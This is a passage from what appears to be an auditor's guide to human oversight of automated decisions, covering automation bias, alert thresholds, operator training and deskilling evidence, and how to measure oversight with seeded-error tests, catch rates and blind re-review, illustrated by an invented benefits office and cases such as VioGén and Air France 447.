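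Evidence from radiology seems more encouraging. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the model's standard answer.

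But GPT-4 itself was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it didn't. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where every format was equally right or equally wrong, the step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. It also didn't clearly help radiologists reject mistakes. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, they followed the model in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the standard answer.

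A ranked list of five possible diagnoses did much worse. Radiologists accepted a wrong first diagnosis in 80.0% of cases where its explanation was also wrong. This happened even though the list resembles how doctors normally reason and might be expected to encourage them to consider alternatives. An auditor should therefore ask for test results for the exact format operators will see.

The EDPS also objects that explanations usually describe how a system handles routine cases and may not reveal that it cannot handle the current one. The caseworker needs the warning about operating conditions to recognise such a case.

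### Alert overload

Every extra warning takes time to read, and people who see false warnings learn to ignore the rest. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts on their ordering systems. Overriding was often reasonable because some alerts were irrelevant to the patient, but clinicians who get into the habit may also override important ones.

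AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that in the NHS readers' experiment, the median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks on the image to 34 seconds with four or more. Because readers can dismiss false alarms, the researchers want software makers to prioritize reducing missed cancers, but without adding marks. Those aims conflict if the maker can only change the alert threshold.

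The benefits office would face the same choice. Suppose 100 of its 2,000 monthly refusals are wrong. At one setting, the software puts a warning on 90 of those and on 190 correct refusals, so about one warning in three is justified. A more sensitive setting catches 98 wrong refusals but also marks 760 correct ones, so only about one warning in nine is justified. The office finds at most eight more errors but has 578 more warnings to check. At five minutes each, the extra checks take about 48 hours a month, and caseworkers soon learn that most warnings are false.

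An auditor should ask how many alerts each operator receives in a shift, what share turn out to be justified, and how many can arrive at once. The system should log messages that need no action instead of sending them as alerts. The auditor should also ask who can change the alert threshold, because a manager who wants fewer interruptions could change it without anyone checking which errors no longer trigger an alert.

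### Interface choices and their costs

How carefully operators judge information also depends on the order in which they see it and what they must do before they can move on. The hours in this table are invented.

| Choice | Intended effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The caseworker records a decision before seeing the recommendation | An independent first judgement | Six extra minutes on each of 2,000 refusals come to 200 hours a month |
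| The screen shows how uncertain the software is | More attention to doubtful cases | The office must keep testing calibration, and confident errors may get less scrutiny |
| The caseworker gives a reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing | Equal effort for both answers | One minute per refusal comes to about 33 hours a month, and staff may paste in stock phrases |
| Each reason links to the document behind it | Cheaper checking | The software needs more development, and many people will not open the link |

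*Trusting the Tool* notes that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before seeing it, but this does not remove the bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38 (about 7% of all assessments). Time pressure did not make them abandon correct judgements more often, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

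All the experts in that experiment gave their own estimate first, so the experiment does not show how many more would have switched if they hadn't. The method does give auditors a record of each change of mind to examine. An office that cannot spare 200 hours a month could use the method on a random tenth of refusals, which would take 20 hours a month, as long as caseworkers cannot see the recommendation elsewhere in the file.

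*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 doctors trained in using AI, gives some support for showing operators the system's uncertainty. The doctors diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and half of the advice contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, although the plausible range was 1.4 to 13.9.

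The rating was the average of scores from three other language models, not a measure of ChatGPT's own confidence. This is a sensible precaution, but models can share a mistake and rate it green. The doctors saw the general accuracy figure and the light together, so the trial does not show which helped. An auditor should look separately at the wrong outputs that received a green light, because operators are least likely to check those.

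None of these experiments tested a rule that operators must justify agreement as well as disagreement. The argument for such a rule comes from cases like the Polish employment offices, where advisers had to explain only corrections and hardly ever made one. Requiring a reason either way removes the incentive to agree just to avoid explaining, but a form that accepts "I agree with the system" doesn't require any thought. The office could instead require the caseworker to select the document that supports the decision and state the fact it proves. The auditor can then check a sample of those documents for the stated facts.

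## What training should operators have, and how should it be proved?

Caseworkers need to know what to do with the facts that a well-designed screen shows them. When asked whether they do, organisations tend to provide a list of completed courses. An auditor should ask what each course taught, because the list may mix up three kinds of knowledge.

- **General AI literacy** is a rough idea of what such systems do, how they go wrong and why people trust them too much.
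- **Subject knowledge** is what a person needs to do the job without the system. In the invented benefits office, that means knowing the rules on income and disability well enough to decide a claim from the file.
- **System training** covers one product: which claims this software gets wrong, how to restore a payment it has stopped, and what it does next.

A caseworker with twenty years' experience may not know that the software reads a missing payslip as zero income. The engineer who built that feature knows this, but could not say whether a redundancy payment counts as income. The 44 doctors in the Pakistani trial had subject knowledge and 20 hours of AI training, yet those who received flawed advice still scored lower than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training reduced the harm from flawed advice.

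### AI literacy under Article 4

The AI Act originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) weakened this duty, requiring only measures that "support the development" of literacy, without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a particular level. The duty covers staff and anyone else who operates AI on the organisation's behalf, such as agency workers. The measures must take account of what these people already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect.

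The lawmakers reasoned that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small companies in particular. The Commission must now publish practical examples of compliance, and the European AI Board, which brings together the member states, must recommend common objectives.

Article 4 applies to AI systems of every kind, including a chatbot that a bakery uses to write advertisements, so a light duty is defensible. For the benefits office, the more useful provision is Article 26(2), which requires overseers to have the necessary competence and training. An Article 4 course is not proof that they meet this requirement. Vought's memorandum draws a similar distinction for American agencies, telling them to plan for AI literacy among "non-practitioners" and separately requiring training for the operators of high-impact systems.

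### What should the course contain?

The EDPS report on human oversight sets out a minimum syllabus. The examples and tasks in this table apply it to the benefits office.

| Topic | Example | What the caseworker should be able to do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| How the system works and where it fails | It compares declared income with tax records and handles irregular income badly | Pick out the claims it is most likely to get wrong |
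| Real failures | Closed cases that it wrongly refused, including some that caseworkers confirmed | Find a similar error in an unfamiliar case |
| The procedure and the controls | Overturning a refusal, restoring a payment, halting the fraud software | Do each one on a training copy without help |
| The aim of the review | Preventing wrongful refusals, wrongful payments or both | Explain which error does more harm, and to whom |
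| Criteria for matters of judgement | Whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment | Reach a decision and justify it from the written criteria |

Training courses often leave out the aim of the review, although it changes what an operator looks for. The EDPS notes that a bank that wrongly flags a payment as fraud annoys a customer, while a clinic that misses a breast cancer may let a patient die. If a benefits office never tells its caseworkers which error to worry about, they will probably infer it from their manager's complaints.

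Criteria matter most where no answer is objectively correct. Two caseworkers may reasonably disagree about a missed appointment, for example. Training can still teach them which circumstances count, how much evidence to expect and when to ask a colleague. Without such criteria, an auditor cannot tell whether a caseworker who overrode the software used good judgement or merely had a different opinion.

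The EDPS also wants training to suit people with different levels of experience. New recruits may need to learn the benefit rules first, while experienced staff may need to unlearn the habit of reading the recommendation before the file. The EDPS checklist also includes refresher training on oversight for top management. In the benefits office, managers set the caseloads, so they need to know how long a proper review takes.

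### Does experience of failures make operators more careful?

The EDPS recommends showing operators real failures during training, which it says can reduce automation bias. The 2008 experiment it relies on had more mixed results.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process while doing several tasks at once. An automated aid raised an alarm when a fault occurred and diagnosed it. During training, some participants saw the aid miss faults, while the others were only told that it might fail.

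Participants who had experienced misses later relied less complacently on the alarm and made fewer errors of omission. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the others did, and they followed wrong ones just as often. They had learned to distrust only the function they had seen fail. The experiment had only 24 participants, so it gives no reliable estimate of how large the benefit would be in a real control room or office.

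The result suggests that caseworkers at the benefits office should practise spotting each type of failure separately. A caseworker who has seen the software overlook a merged record may watch for merged records and still sign a wrong refusal. The result is also evidence against the cheapest form of training, a slide warning that the system can make mistakes, which is roughly what the comparison group received.

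Later experiments in the same line of research support letting operators experience their first automation failure in training, where no claimant loses money. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed and whether they had seen it fail before. Failures affected people more than a run of good performance did. In *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance*, people diagnosed and managed a fault significantly worse the first time their aid broke down.

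A review of the research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, is more pessimistic. It concludes that complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, that it affects experts too, and that simple practice does not overcome it. It also concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. This is compatible with the results of Bahner and colleagues, who reduced one kind of error but not the other. An office is therefore unlikely to improve much if it responds to every missed error by retraining caseworkers without changing their caseload.

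Repeating the experience on the job is one way to keep it fresh. Airport security uses Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of real luggage at unpredictable moments. Screeners learn at once whether they spotted the weapon. The EDPS recommends the technique as a model for keeping other operators alert. The immediate feedback also makes it a form of training, which would help a caseworker who might otherwise never find out that they had confirmed a wrong refusal.

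### Can operators lose the skill they need?

Subject knowledge can fade after an operator has proved it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people. Software that decides the easy claims leaves caseworkers with the hard ones, and with fewer ordinary cases to practise on.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI software that marks suspicious growths on the screen and, as part of a trial, used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those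 done on AI-free days in the three months after.

Before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After it arrived, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it, a fall of 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had almost 28 years' experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. On days when the software was on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was not significantly different from the rate before it arrived. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the fall was mostly in less dangerous growths.

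#### What else could explain the fall?

The study was observational, and the patients before and after may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Diagnostic colonoscopies, including those with AI, also rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that busier and more tired doctors might have found less. The doctors' total workload may have grown less than this, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres used the free capacity for patients on the waiting list.

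Osmani also doubted that doctors with such long experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits. The study also supports him in that the doctors still did 47% of their diagnostic examinations without the software after it arrived, so they had plenty of practice. They may have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen and searched less actively when working without the software.

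Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal under the same title, called the change "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise less of what a tool does reliably and focus on other parts of the job. They considered this safe only if institutions preserve the skills people need when the tool is missing or wrong. They recommended scheduled practice without AI and separate audits of performance with and without it. The Polish doctors already did plenty of unaided work and their detection rate still fell, so practice alone may not be enough, but the audits would have revealed the fall. In their reply, the Polish researchers called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials.

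#### The Norwegian follow-up

A trial at three Norwegian clinics found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had detection software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

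| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's rate differed significantly from its starting level, but three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so their figures are unreliable.

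The two studies measured different situations. In Poland, doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas in Norway they had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary and disappear once people stop using the software. That is reassuring for a clinic that abandons its AI, but less so for one whose system crashes, because the doctors there will be in the same position as the Polish ones.

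The wider literature is inconclusive. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) even report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but the comparison involved only six people.

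An organisation can test its own staff, so an auditor does not have to wait for researchers to agree. The Polish researchers could detect a change only because the centres had records from before they started using the software. The benefits office should therefore test its caseworkers before it switches its software on, which few organisations think to do in time.

### Air France 447 and how pilots prove competence

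In 2009 ice briefly blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand. They became confused and did not recognise that the aircraft had stalled, which means its wings no longer produced enough lift. All 228 people on board died.

The pilots of Air France Flight 447 were licensed to fly the A330. But French investigators found that the two co-pilots, who were at the controls when the autopilot disconnected, had no high-altitude training in flying by hand or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Automation normally flew that part of the journey, so they had little chance to learn these skills on the job either.

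Aviation has several separate checks on competence, and most other fields that use automation have nothing comparable.

- **Type training.** A general licence does not allow a pilot to fly an airliner. The pilot also needs a rating for that type of aircraft, which takes classroom instruction, simulator sessions and a test with an examiner.
- **Simulator checks.** Airline pilots in the EU must pass a proficiency check every six months. It includes emergencies that they may never meet in service, such as an engine failure during take-off.
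- **Recency.** Under both EU and US rules, pilots generally may not carry passengers unless they have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days.

These checks prove only the skills they cover. A pilot could meet the recency rule with three landings and not have flown by hand at cruising altitude for years. Type training has the same weakness if the manufacturer leaves something out, as Boeing did with MCAS on the 737 MAX. Regulators have filled some of the gaps. Since 2019, US airlines have had to train their pilots in simulators to fly by hand without reliable airspeed and to recover from a full stall.

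The benefits office could copy the structure at much lower cost. A caseworker would pass a test on this particular software before supervising it, then retake it at fixed intervals, with rare failures included, and after a long absence. The office would have to add new failures to the test as it discovers them.

### What proof should an auditor demand?

Attendance records can show which operators had no training, but not what the others learned. A quiz at the end of an online course is little better if it tests the definition of automation bias and people can retake it until they pass.

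#### A pass mark on unfamiliar cases

The strongest evidence is a test on realistic cases that the operator has not seen, some of which the system got wrong. Suppose the benefits office takes 40 closed claims that the software recommended refusing. Experienced staff have agreed that 30 of the recommendations were right and 10 were wrong. To pass, a caseworker must overturn at least 8 of the 10 wrong refusals and uphold at least 27 of the 30 correct ones.

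The test needs both marks. A caseworker who agreed with the software every time would get 30 of the 40 cases right and score 75% overall. If the test had the 5% error rate assumed earlier for the office's refusals, only 2 of the 40 would be wrong, and the same caseworker would score 95% without reading any files. In the test with 10 errors, a caseworker who overturned every refusal would catch all the errors but fail on the correct refusals.

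A test with ten errors is enough to distinguish good caseworkers from poor ones, though not perfectly. A caseworker who usually catches half of such errors would still catch at least 8 out of 10 about 5% of the time by luck. One who usually catches 90% would miss that mark about 7% of the time, so the office should allow a second attempt with new cases. At 12 minutes a claim, the test takes eight hours. That is long, but the caseworker will go on to review about 2,400 refusals a year.

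The auditor should check that the test uses the same screen and time limit as ordinary work, and that someone other than the trainer picked the cases. For matters of judgement, two examiners can mark the caseworker's reasons against the written criteria. The caseworker should also restore a payment and halt the software, both on a training copy. The auditor can also ask how many people have failed, because a test that everyone passes may be too easy.

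#### Periodic work without the system

The EDPS checklist's test of unaided decisions shows how caseworkers would cope if the software were unavailable, which the 40-case test of wrong recommendations doesn't measure. Every three months, each caseworker might decide 20 closed claims from the file, with the software's recommendation hidden. This takes four hours per person and gives the office 200 decisions to compare with its results from before it had the software.

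With two hundred decisions, the office would notice a collapse in skill but could easily miss a fall of 6 percentage points like the one in Poland, so it should look at the trend over several quarters. Individual scores on 20 claims vary too much to justify disciplining anyone. If caseworkers fear that a poor result will count against them, they will also find ways to see the recommendation.

#### Retraining when the system changes

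Suppose an update gives the software monthly payroll data, and it now handles irregular income well but makes mistakes on people who have two employers. Caseworkers who learned to distrust its results on irregular income will be checking the wrong cases.

Training records should state which software version each caseworker was tested on. An auditor can then check whether any caseworker signed refusals after an update but before passing a test on the new version. Some updates, such as a corrected spelling mistake on the screen, do not require a new course. The office needs a written rule for deciding which updates do, and a contract that requires the software company to describe each change before releasing it.

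The results should also guide changes to the system itself. A caseworker who keeps missing errors about foreign pensions needs help, but if eight out of ten miss them, the cause is more likely to be the course, the screen or the caseload, and retraining all eight will probably produce the same result next year.

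## How can an auditor measure whether human oversight works?

An auditor has to measure what operators do about the system's errors in ordinary work, because a caseworker who passed a test on 40 claims in March may be approving everything by November, when the queue is longer and nobody is watching. Organisations often offer the override rate (the share of all outputs that operators change or reject) because their software already logs it, but on its own this rate is very weak evidence of whether oversight works.

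### VioGén: what does 95% agreement mean?

Since 2007, police in most of Spain have used a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. When a woman reports him, an officer fills in a form with 35 risk indicators. The software adds up their weights and assigns one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme". The level determines how much protection the police give her.

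Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, offered the interior ministry a free internal audit of VioGén and asked for the data behind the system. The ministry neither accepted the offer nor provided the data, so Eticas based *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) on public records of women killed by partners and on the experiences of survivors, lawyers and support groups.

According to the Eticas audit, officers kept the software's rating in 95% of cases. Eticas took this figure from a 2014 study, as did AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, so it predates the 2019 questionnaire that the audit describes. The EDPS nevertheless repeats it as a finding of the audit. An auditor who receives an override rate should first ask which year and system version it comes from.

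Eticas interprets the 95% agreement rate as a sign that officers defer to the software instead of using their own judgement. That may be right, especially since Eticas also cites a report that officers relied on the ratings more when the pandemic increased their workload. But careful officers would produce the same figure if the software was right 95% of the time. Officers can also raise a rating but not lower it, so one who thinks a rating is too high has to leave it unchanged, and the log records this as agreement.

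An auditor also cannot tell whether oversight works from what later happened to the women. *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (The Star, 2024) reports that police in Madrid accepted a "low risk" score for Lobna Hemid, whose husband killed her seven weeks after his release. Her death shows how serious a missed error can be, but not how many such errors officers miss, and the article also reports that the system has reduced repeat attacks overall. If nobody attacks a woman whom the software rated high-risk, the rating may have been wrong or the protection may have worked. Researchers would need a control group to tell which, and Eticas says that is impossible for legal and ethical reasons.

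### Catch rate, wrongful overrides and remaining error

An auditor can measure the effect of overrides with three other figures. The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that operators correct. The wrongful override rate is the share of its correct outputs that operators replace with wrong ones. Remaining error is the share of all final decisions that are wrong.

Suppose the software in the invented benefits office makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, of which 500 are wrong, and caseworkers override 300. The table compares a good month with a bad one.

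| Measure | Calculation | Good month: 200 errors corrected, 100 right decisions spoiled | Bad month: 60 errors corrected, 240 right decisions spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Overrides ÷ all decisions | 3% | 3% |
| Catch rate | Errors corrected ÷ 500 errors | 40% | 12% |
| Wrongful override rate | Right decisions spoiled ÷ 9,500 right decisions | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| Remaining error | (500 − corrected + spoiled) ÷ 10,000 | 4% | 6.8% |

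Without caseworkers, the error rate would have been 5%. The caseworkers lowered it in the good month and raised it in the bad one, yet the override rate was 3% in both. Even an auditor who knew that the software had made 500 errors could conclude from the 300 logged overrides only that the error rate after overrides was between 2% and 8%.

For yes-or-no decisions, oversight reduces errors only if operators correct more decisions than they spoil. With 5% of outputs wrong, there are 19 right outputs for every wrong one, so the catch rate has to be more than 19 times the wrongful override rate. If an update cut the software's error rate to 1%, the catch rate would have to be more than 99 times the wrongful override rate. Caseworkers who kept the good month's two rates would then correct 40 of the 100 errors in 10,000 decisions and spoil about 104 right decisions, raising the error rate from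 1% to about 1.6%. They might override less as the software improved, but an auditor should check this.

Counting all errors equally can also mislead, because a wrongful refusal usually does more harm than a wrongful payment. An office could reasonably accept a few more wrongful payments to prevent wrongful refusals, so the auditor should report the two separately. On a scale with several levels, like VioGén's, an operator can move a rating in the right direction but not far enough, so the auditor has to decide beforehand what counts as a correction.

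### Seeded error tests

To calculate a catch rate, the auditor has to know which outputs were wrong. In a seeded error test, the organisation places known wrong outputs among real ones and counts how many the operators correct.

Threat Image Projection shows airport screeners images of fictional weapons, both to keep them alert and to test whether they notice threats. The images appear on roughly 1% to 4% of passengers' bags, and the machine records whether the screener presses a button to report them. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes feedback on false alarms as well as on hits and misses. Many airports retrain screeners whose detection rate falls below a minimum and require them to pass an image test before they go back to work.

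The benefits office could run a similar test on its 2,000 monthly refusals.

1. Collect errors that the software has really made, from appeals, complaints and past reviews, and note how common each type is.
2. Write fictitious claims that reproduce them. Two experienced caseworkers who will not take the test decide each claim from the file, and the office drops any claim on which they disagree or which nobody could get right from the information on the screen.
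3. Write an equal number of fictitious claims that the software correctly refuses, so that a caseworker cannot do well by overturning everything suspicious.
4. Put both kinds into the ordinary queue at random times. Forty of each a month would raise the share of wrong refusals that caseworkers see from 5% to just under 7%.
5. Block the fictitious decisions before they reach the bank, the print queue, the office's statistics or any data used to retrain the software.
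6. Record the final decision on each claim and the time the caseworker took.
7. Divide the number of seeded errors corrected by the number seeded, and give caseworkers their results. If the auditor wants to know how staff perform without coaching, the feedback should wait until the test is over.

The office should record the final decision, not just whether the caseworker had doubts. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) had 12 experts score teaching videos, first alone and then with an AI system's scores visible. Some of the system's scores had been altered without the experts' knowledge. The analysis kept 26 of the 34 planted errors, dropping those where the right answer was unclear or required outside knowledge. The experts said they disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the system's correct scores. They caught 55% of the errors that were off by four points, but only 29% of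 those off by two.

Yet the experts changed their own scores about equally often whether the system's score was planted (21%) or correct (17%). This did little harm in the experiment, because an expert who rejected a planted score could keep the one they had already given. But in the benefits office, the software's refusal stands unless somebody changes it, so a caseworker who notices an error and signs anyway does not protect the claimant.

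The 10% false alarm rate deserves as much attention as the 44% detection rate. If caseworkers overrode the software at those rates, they would correct 220 of the 500 errors but also reverse 950 correct decisions, and the error rate would rise from 5% to 12.3%.

#### How many seeded errors are enough?

If caseworkers catch 40 of 100 seeded errors, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the true catch rate probably lies between 30% and 50%. The formula for the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the catch rate and *n* is the number of seeded errors. Halving the margin takes four times as many seeded errors. If the office seeds 40 errors a month, it would need two and a half months to seed 100 and ten months to seed 400.

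The formula treats the errors as independent. If most of the misses come from two tired caseworkers or one confusing type of claim, the real margin of error is wider. Comparing two tests requires larger samples, because a rise from 40% to 50% between tests of 100 errors each could easily be chance.

With ten seeded errors per caseworker, the margin of error for one person is about 30 percentage points, which is too wide to appraise their work. Hofer and Schwaninger likewise recommended aggregating the airport data before assessing individual screeners.

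A seeded test also measures wrongful overrides poorly, because they are rare. If caseworkers wrongly override 1% of correct decisions, a test with 100 correctly decided claims will produce about one wrongful override.

#### Testing where real people could be hurt

The EDPS checklist allows artificial anomalies only if they harm nobody. An auditor therefore can't change a real claimant's approval to a refusal to see whether the caseworker notices, because at a 40% catch rate the caseworker would miss most of these changes. Fictitious claims avoid this problem, but reviewing 80 a month at 12 minutes each takes 16 hours that caseworkers would otherwise spend on real claimants. In a hospital or a control room, a false emergency could draw someone away from a real one, so the test should use a simulator or replayed cases.

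The organisation should tell operators that it runs such tests and how it uses the results, but not when the tests happen or which cases they use. ICO's *Human review*, part of the UK regulator's audit guidance, lists a related exercise, "mystery shopping", in which the reviewer receives deliberately misleading information. Staff who discover such an exercise by accident may reasonably wonder what else the organisation has hidden from them.

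#### What happens when staff know about the test?

People who expect planted errors usually look harder. They may also learn to recognise the planted ones, as some airport screeners do when projected images don't look quite real. In an office, the giveaway might be an unusual surname or a file created at midnight. Planting errors also makes errors more common, and people find common things more easily. All three effects raise the measured catch rate, so the auditor should treat it as an optimistic estimate of everyday performance.

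A simple check after the test is to give caseworkers 20 fictitious and 20 real claims and ask them which are which. If they get many more than half right, they can recognise the fictitious claims, and the office needs more realistic ones.

The length of a shift may also affect the catch rate. EU rules let airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, to keep their performance from declining, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over time. An office that spreads its seeded claims across the day could compare the catch rates at 9 a.m. and 4 p.m.

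The auditor should also count the results to check whether any are missing. In 2016 GAO reported that some US airports had not sent their projection results to the national database, partly because of incompatible software. The Transportation Security Administration, which screens passengers, could therefore make only limited use of the data to improve training. The agency has since acted on GAO's recommendation. According to GAO, the agency had also found that the pass rates from one of its covert tests with role players were unreliable. If the benefits office seeded 100 errors but has results for only 71, the auditor needs to know what happened to the other 29 before calculating anything.

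#### Does the catch rate apply to real errors?

A test that uses planted errors measures only how well operators catch the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers by planting 100 errors in research papers. It names its reliance on planted errors as its most important limitation, because nobody knows whether they resemble the errors in real papers or how common each kind is. The AI reviewers had particular trouble with errors of omission.

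The mix of error types in a test can greatly change the measured catch rate. Suppose caseworkers catch 80% of arithmetic errors but only 20% of errors caused by a missing document. A test with equal numbers of each gives a catch rate of 50%. If missing documents cause four fifths of the software's real errors, the true rate is 32%. The office should therefore record how common each type is at the start and weight the test results to match.

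A catch rate measured at one setting may not hold at another either. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested 801 untrained people on pairs of similar faces, including pairs of different people whom commercial face recognition software had wrongly matched. Reviewers failed to reject 8.5% of the false matches at the least strict of three settings and 21% at the strictest. A strict setting lets fewer false matches through, but the ones that remain are of people who look very alike. At the strictest setting, the reviewers' miss rate also varied nearly twofold between four algorithms of comparable accuracy.

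The same reviewers recognised only 67% of the genuine matches. Three quarters of the pairs in the test showed different people, which may have made the reviewers too ready to say "different". They also did not see the software's decision, and Edakoth and colleagues warn that seeing it could make people catch fewer errors. An auditor should therefore accept a catch rate only for the software version and settings the organisation tested, and ask for a new test when either changes.

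### Deciding the cases again

Blind re-review measures performance on the system's real errors. Experienced staff decide a sample of past cases again from the original file, without seeing the software's recommendation or the first caseworker's decision. The EDPS describes a live version, in which two operators assess the same case in parallel without knowing each other's decisions. Seeing the first operator's answer can influence the second just as a recommendation can.

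It is more efficient to sample the overrides and the untouched decisions separately, because a simple random sample of a tenth of the office's 10,000 decisions would contain only about 30 overrides. For the good month, the office might re-review all 300 overrides and find that 200 were right and 100 wrong. It might also re-review 500 of the 9,700 untouched decisions and find 15 errors, which suggests about 291 errors among all 9,700. The estimated catch rate is 200 ÷ (200 + 291), or 41%.

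With only fifteen errors, the total missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 160 to 480, and the catch rate from 29% to 56%. Re-reviewing 800 cases at 12 minutes each takes 160 hours, which is a lot of work for such a wide range, but it measures how caseworkers handled real claims before they knew anyone would check. If the seeded test gave a catch rate of 75% and the re-review gave 41%, caseworkers have probably learned to spot the fictitious claims, or those claims were too easy.

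The EDPS points out that organisations review sampled cases after the decisions have taken effect, and that people outside the sample may never learn of an error in their own case. It recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. An auditor who does this has to weight the results to match the full caseload, or the error rate will look worse than it is. In its guidance, the ICO asks organisations to document the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and tolerance, and to have a way to reopen decisions if a reviewer proves unreliable.

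#### Who decides what the right answer was?

Re-review works only if experienced staff can tell which decisions were right, which they sometimes cannot. In the teaching video experiment, experts who scored independently agreed only moderately. Dong and colleagues had one researcher settle the correct scores after reading both the experts' and the AI system's comments. Seeing the system's scores reduced the experts' average error by 0.14 points on a five-point scale when measured against that researcher's scores, but by 0.05 to 0.10 points when measured against standards based only on the experts' own independent scores.

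If re-reviewers can see the software's reasoning, both the software and the caseworkers who followed it could look better than they are. Two re-reviewers should decide each case separately, and a third should review any case on which they disagree. The auditor should also report how many cases had no agreed answer, because an override in those cases can't be counted as correct or incorrect.

#### Where do the missed errors get through?

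The software will have flagged some of the errors that caseworkers missed, but not others. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in US food benefits, models flagging and correction separately. Its standard assumption is that AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags, so reviewers correct 64% of the detectable errors.

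In the version where staff review only what the AI flags, 21 jurisdictions reached the error target if reviewers corrected every flagged error, and 17 if they corrected 60%. Lowering the AI's detection rate from 100% to 60% reduced the number by the same amount. These results come from modeled assumptions rather than observations of real reviewers, but they show why one overall catch rate is a poor guide to what needs fixing. If most of the errors missed in the benefits office had no warning, the software needs attention, and caseworkers should check more unflagged cases. If caseworkers signed the decisions despite a warning, the auditor should look at workload and training.

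### Are the person and the system better together?

Remaining error shows only whether caseworkers improve on the software. To find out whether the software improves on the caseworkers, or whether the office would do better with only one of them, the auditor needs three error rates on comparable cases: caseworkers alone, the software alone and both together.

The office could take several hundred closed claims with agreed answers and divide them at random. Each caseworker would decide some without the software and others with it, under the usual time limit, and never see the same claim twice. The office could calculate the software's own error rate from its original recommendations. Suppose caseworkers alone get 8% wrong and the software alone gets 5% wrong. If caseworkers using the software get 4% wrong, they do better than either alone, so both contribute. If they get 6.8% wrong, as in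 the bad month, the software has made the caseworkers more accurate, but it would have made fewer errors without them.

Earlier research found roughly this pattern on average. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone covered 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were in tasks that involved choosing between options, while tasks that involved creating something went better. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at a task, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better.

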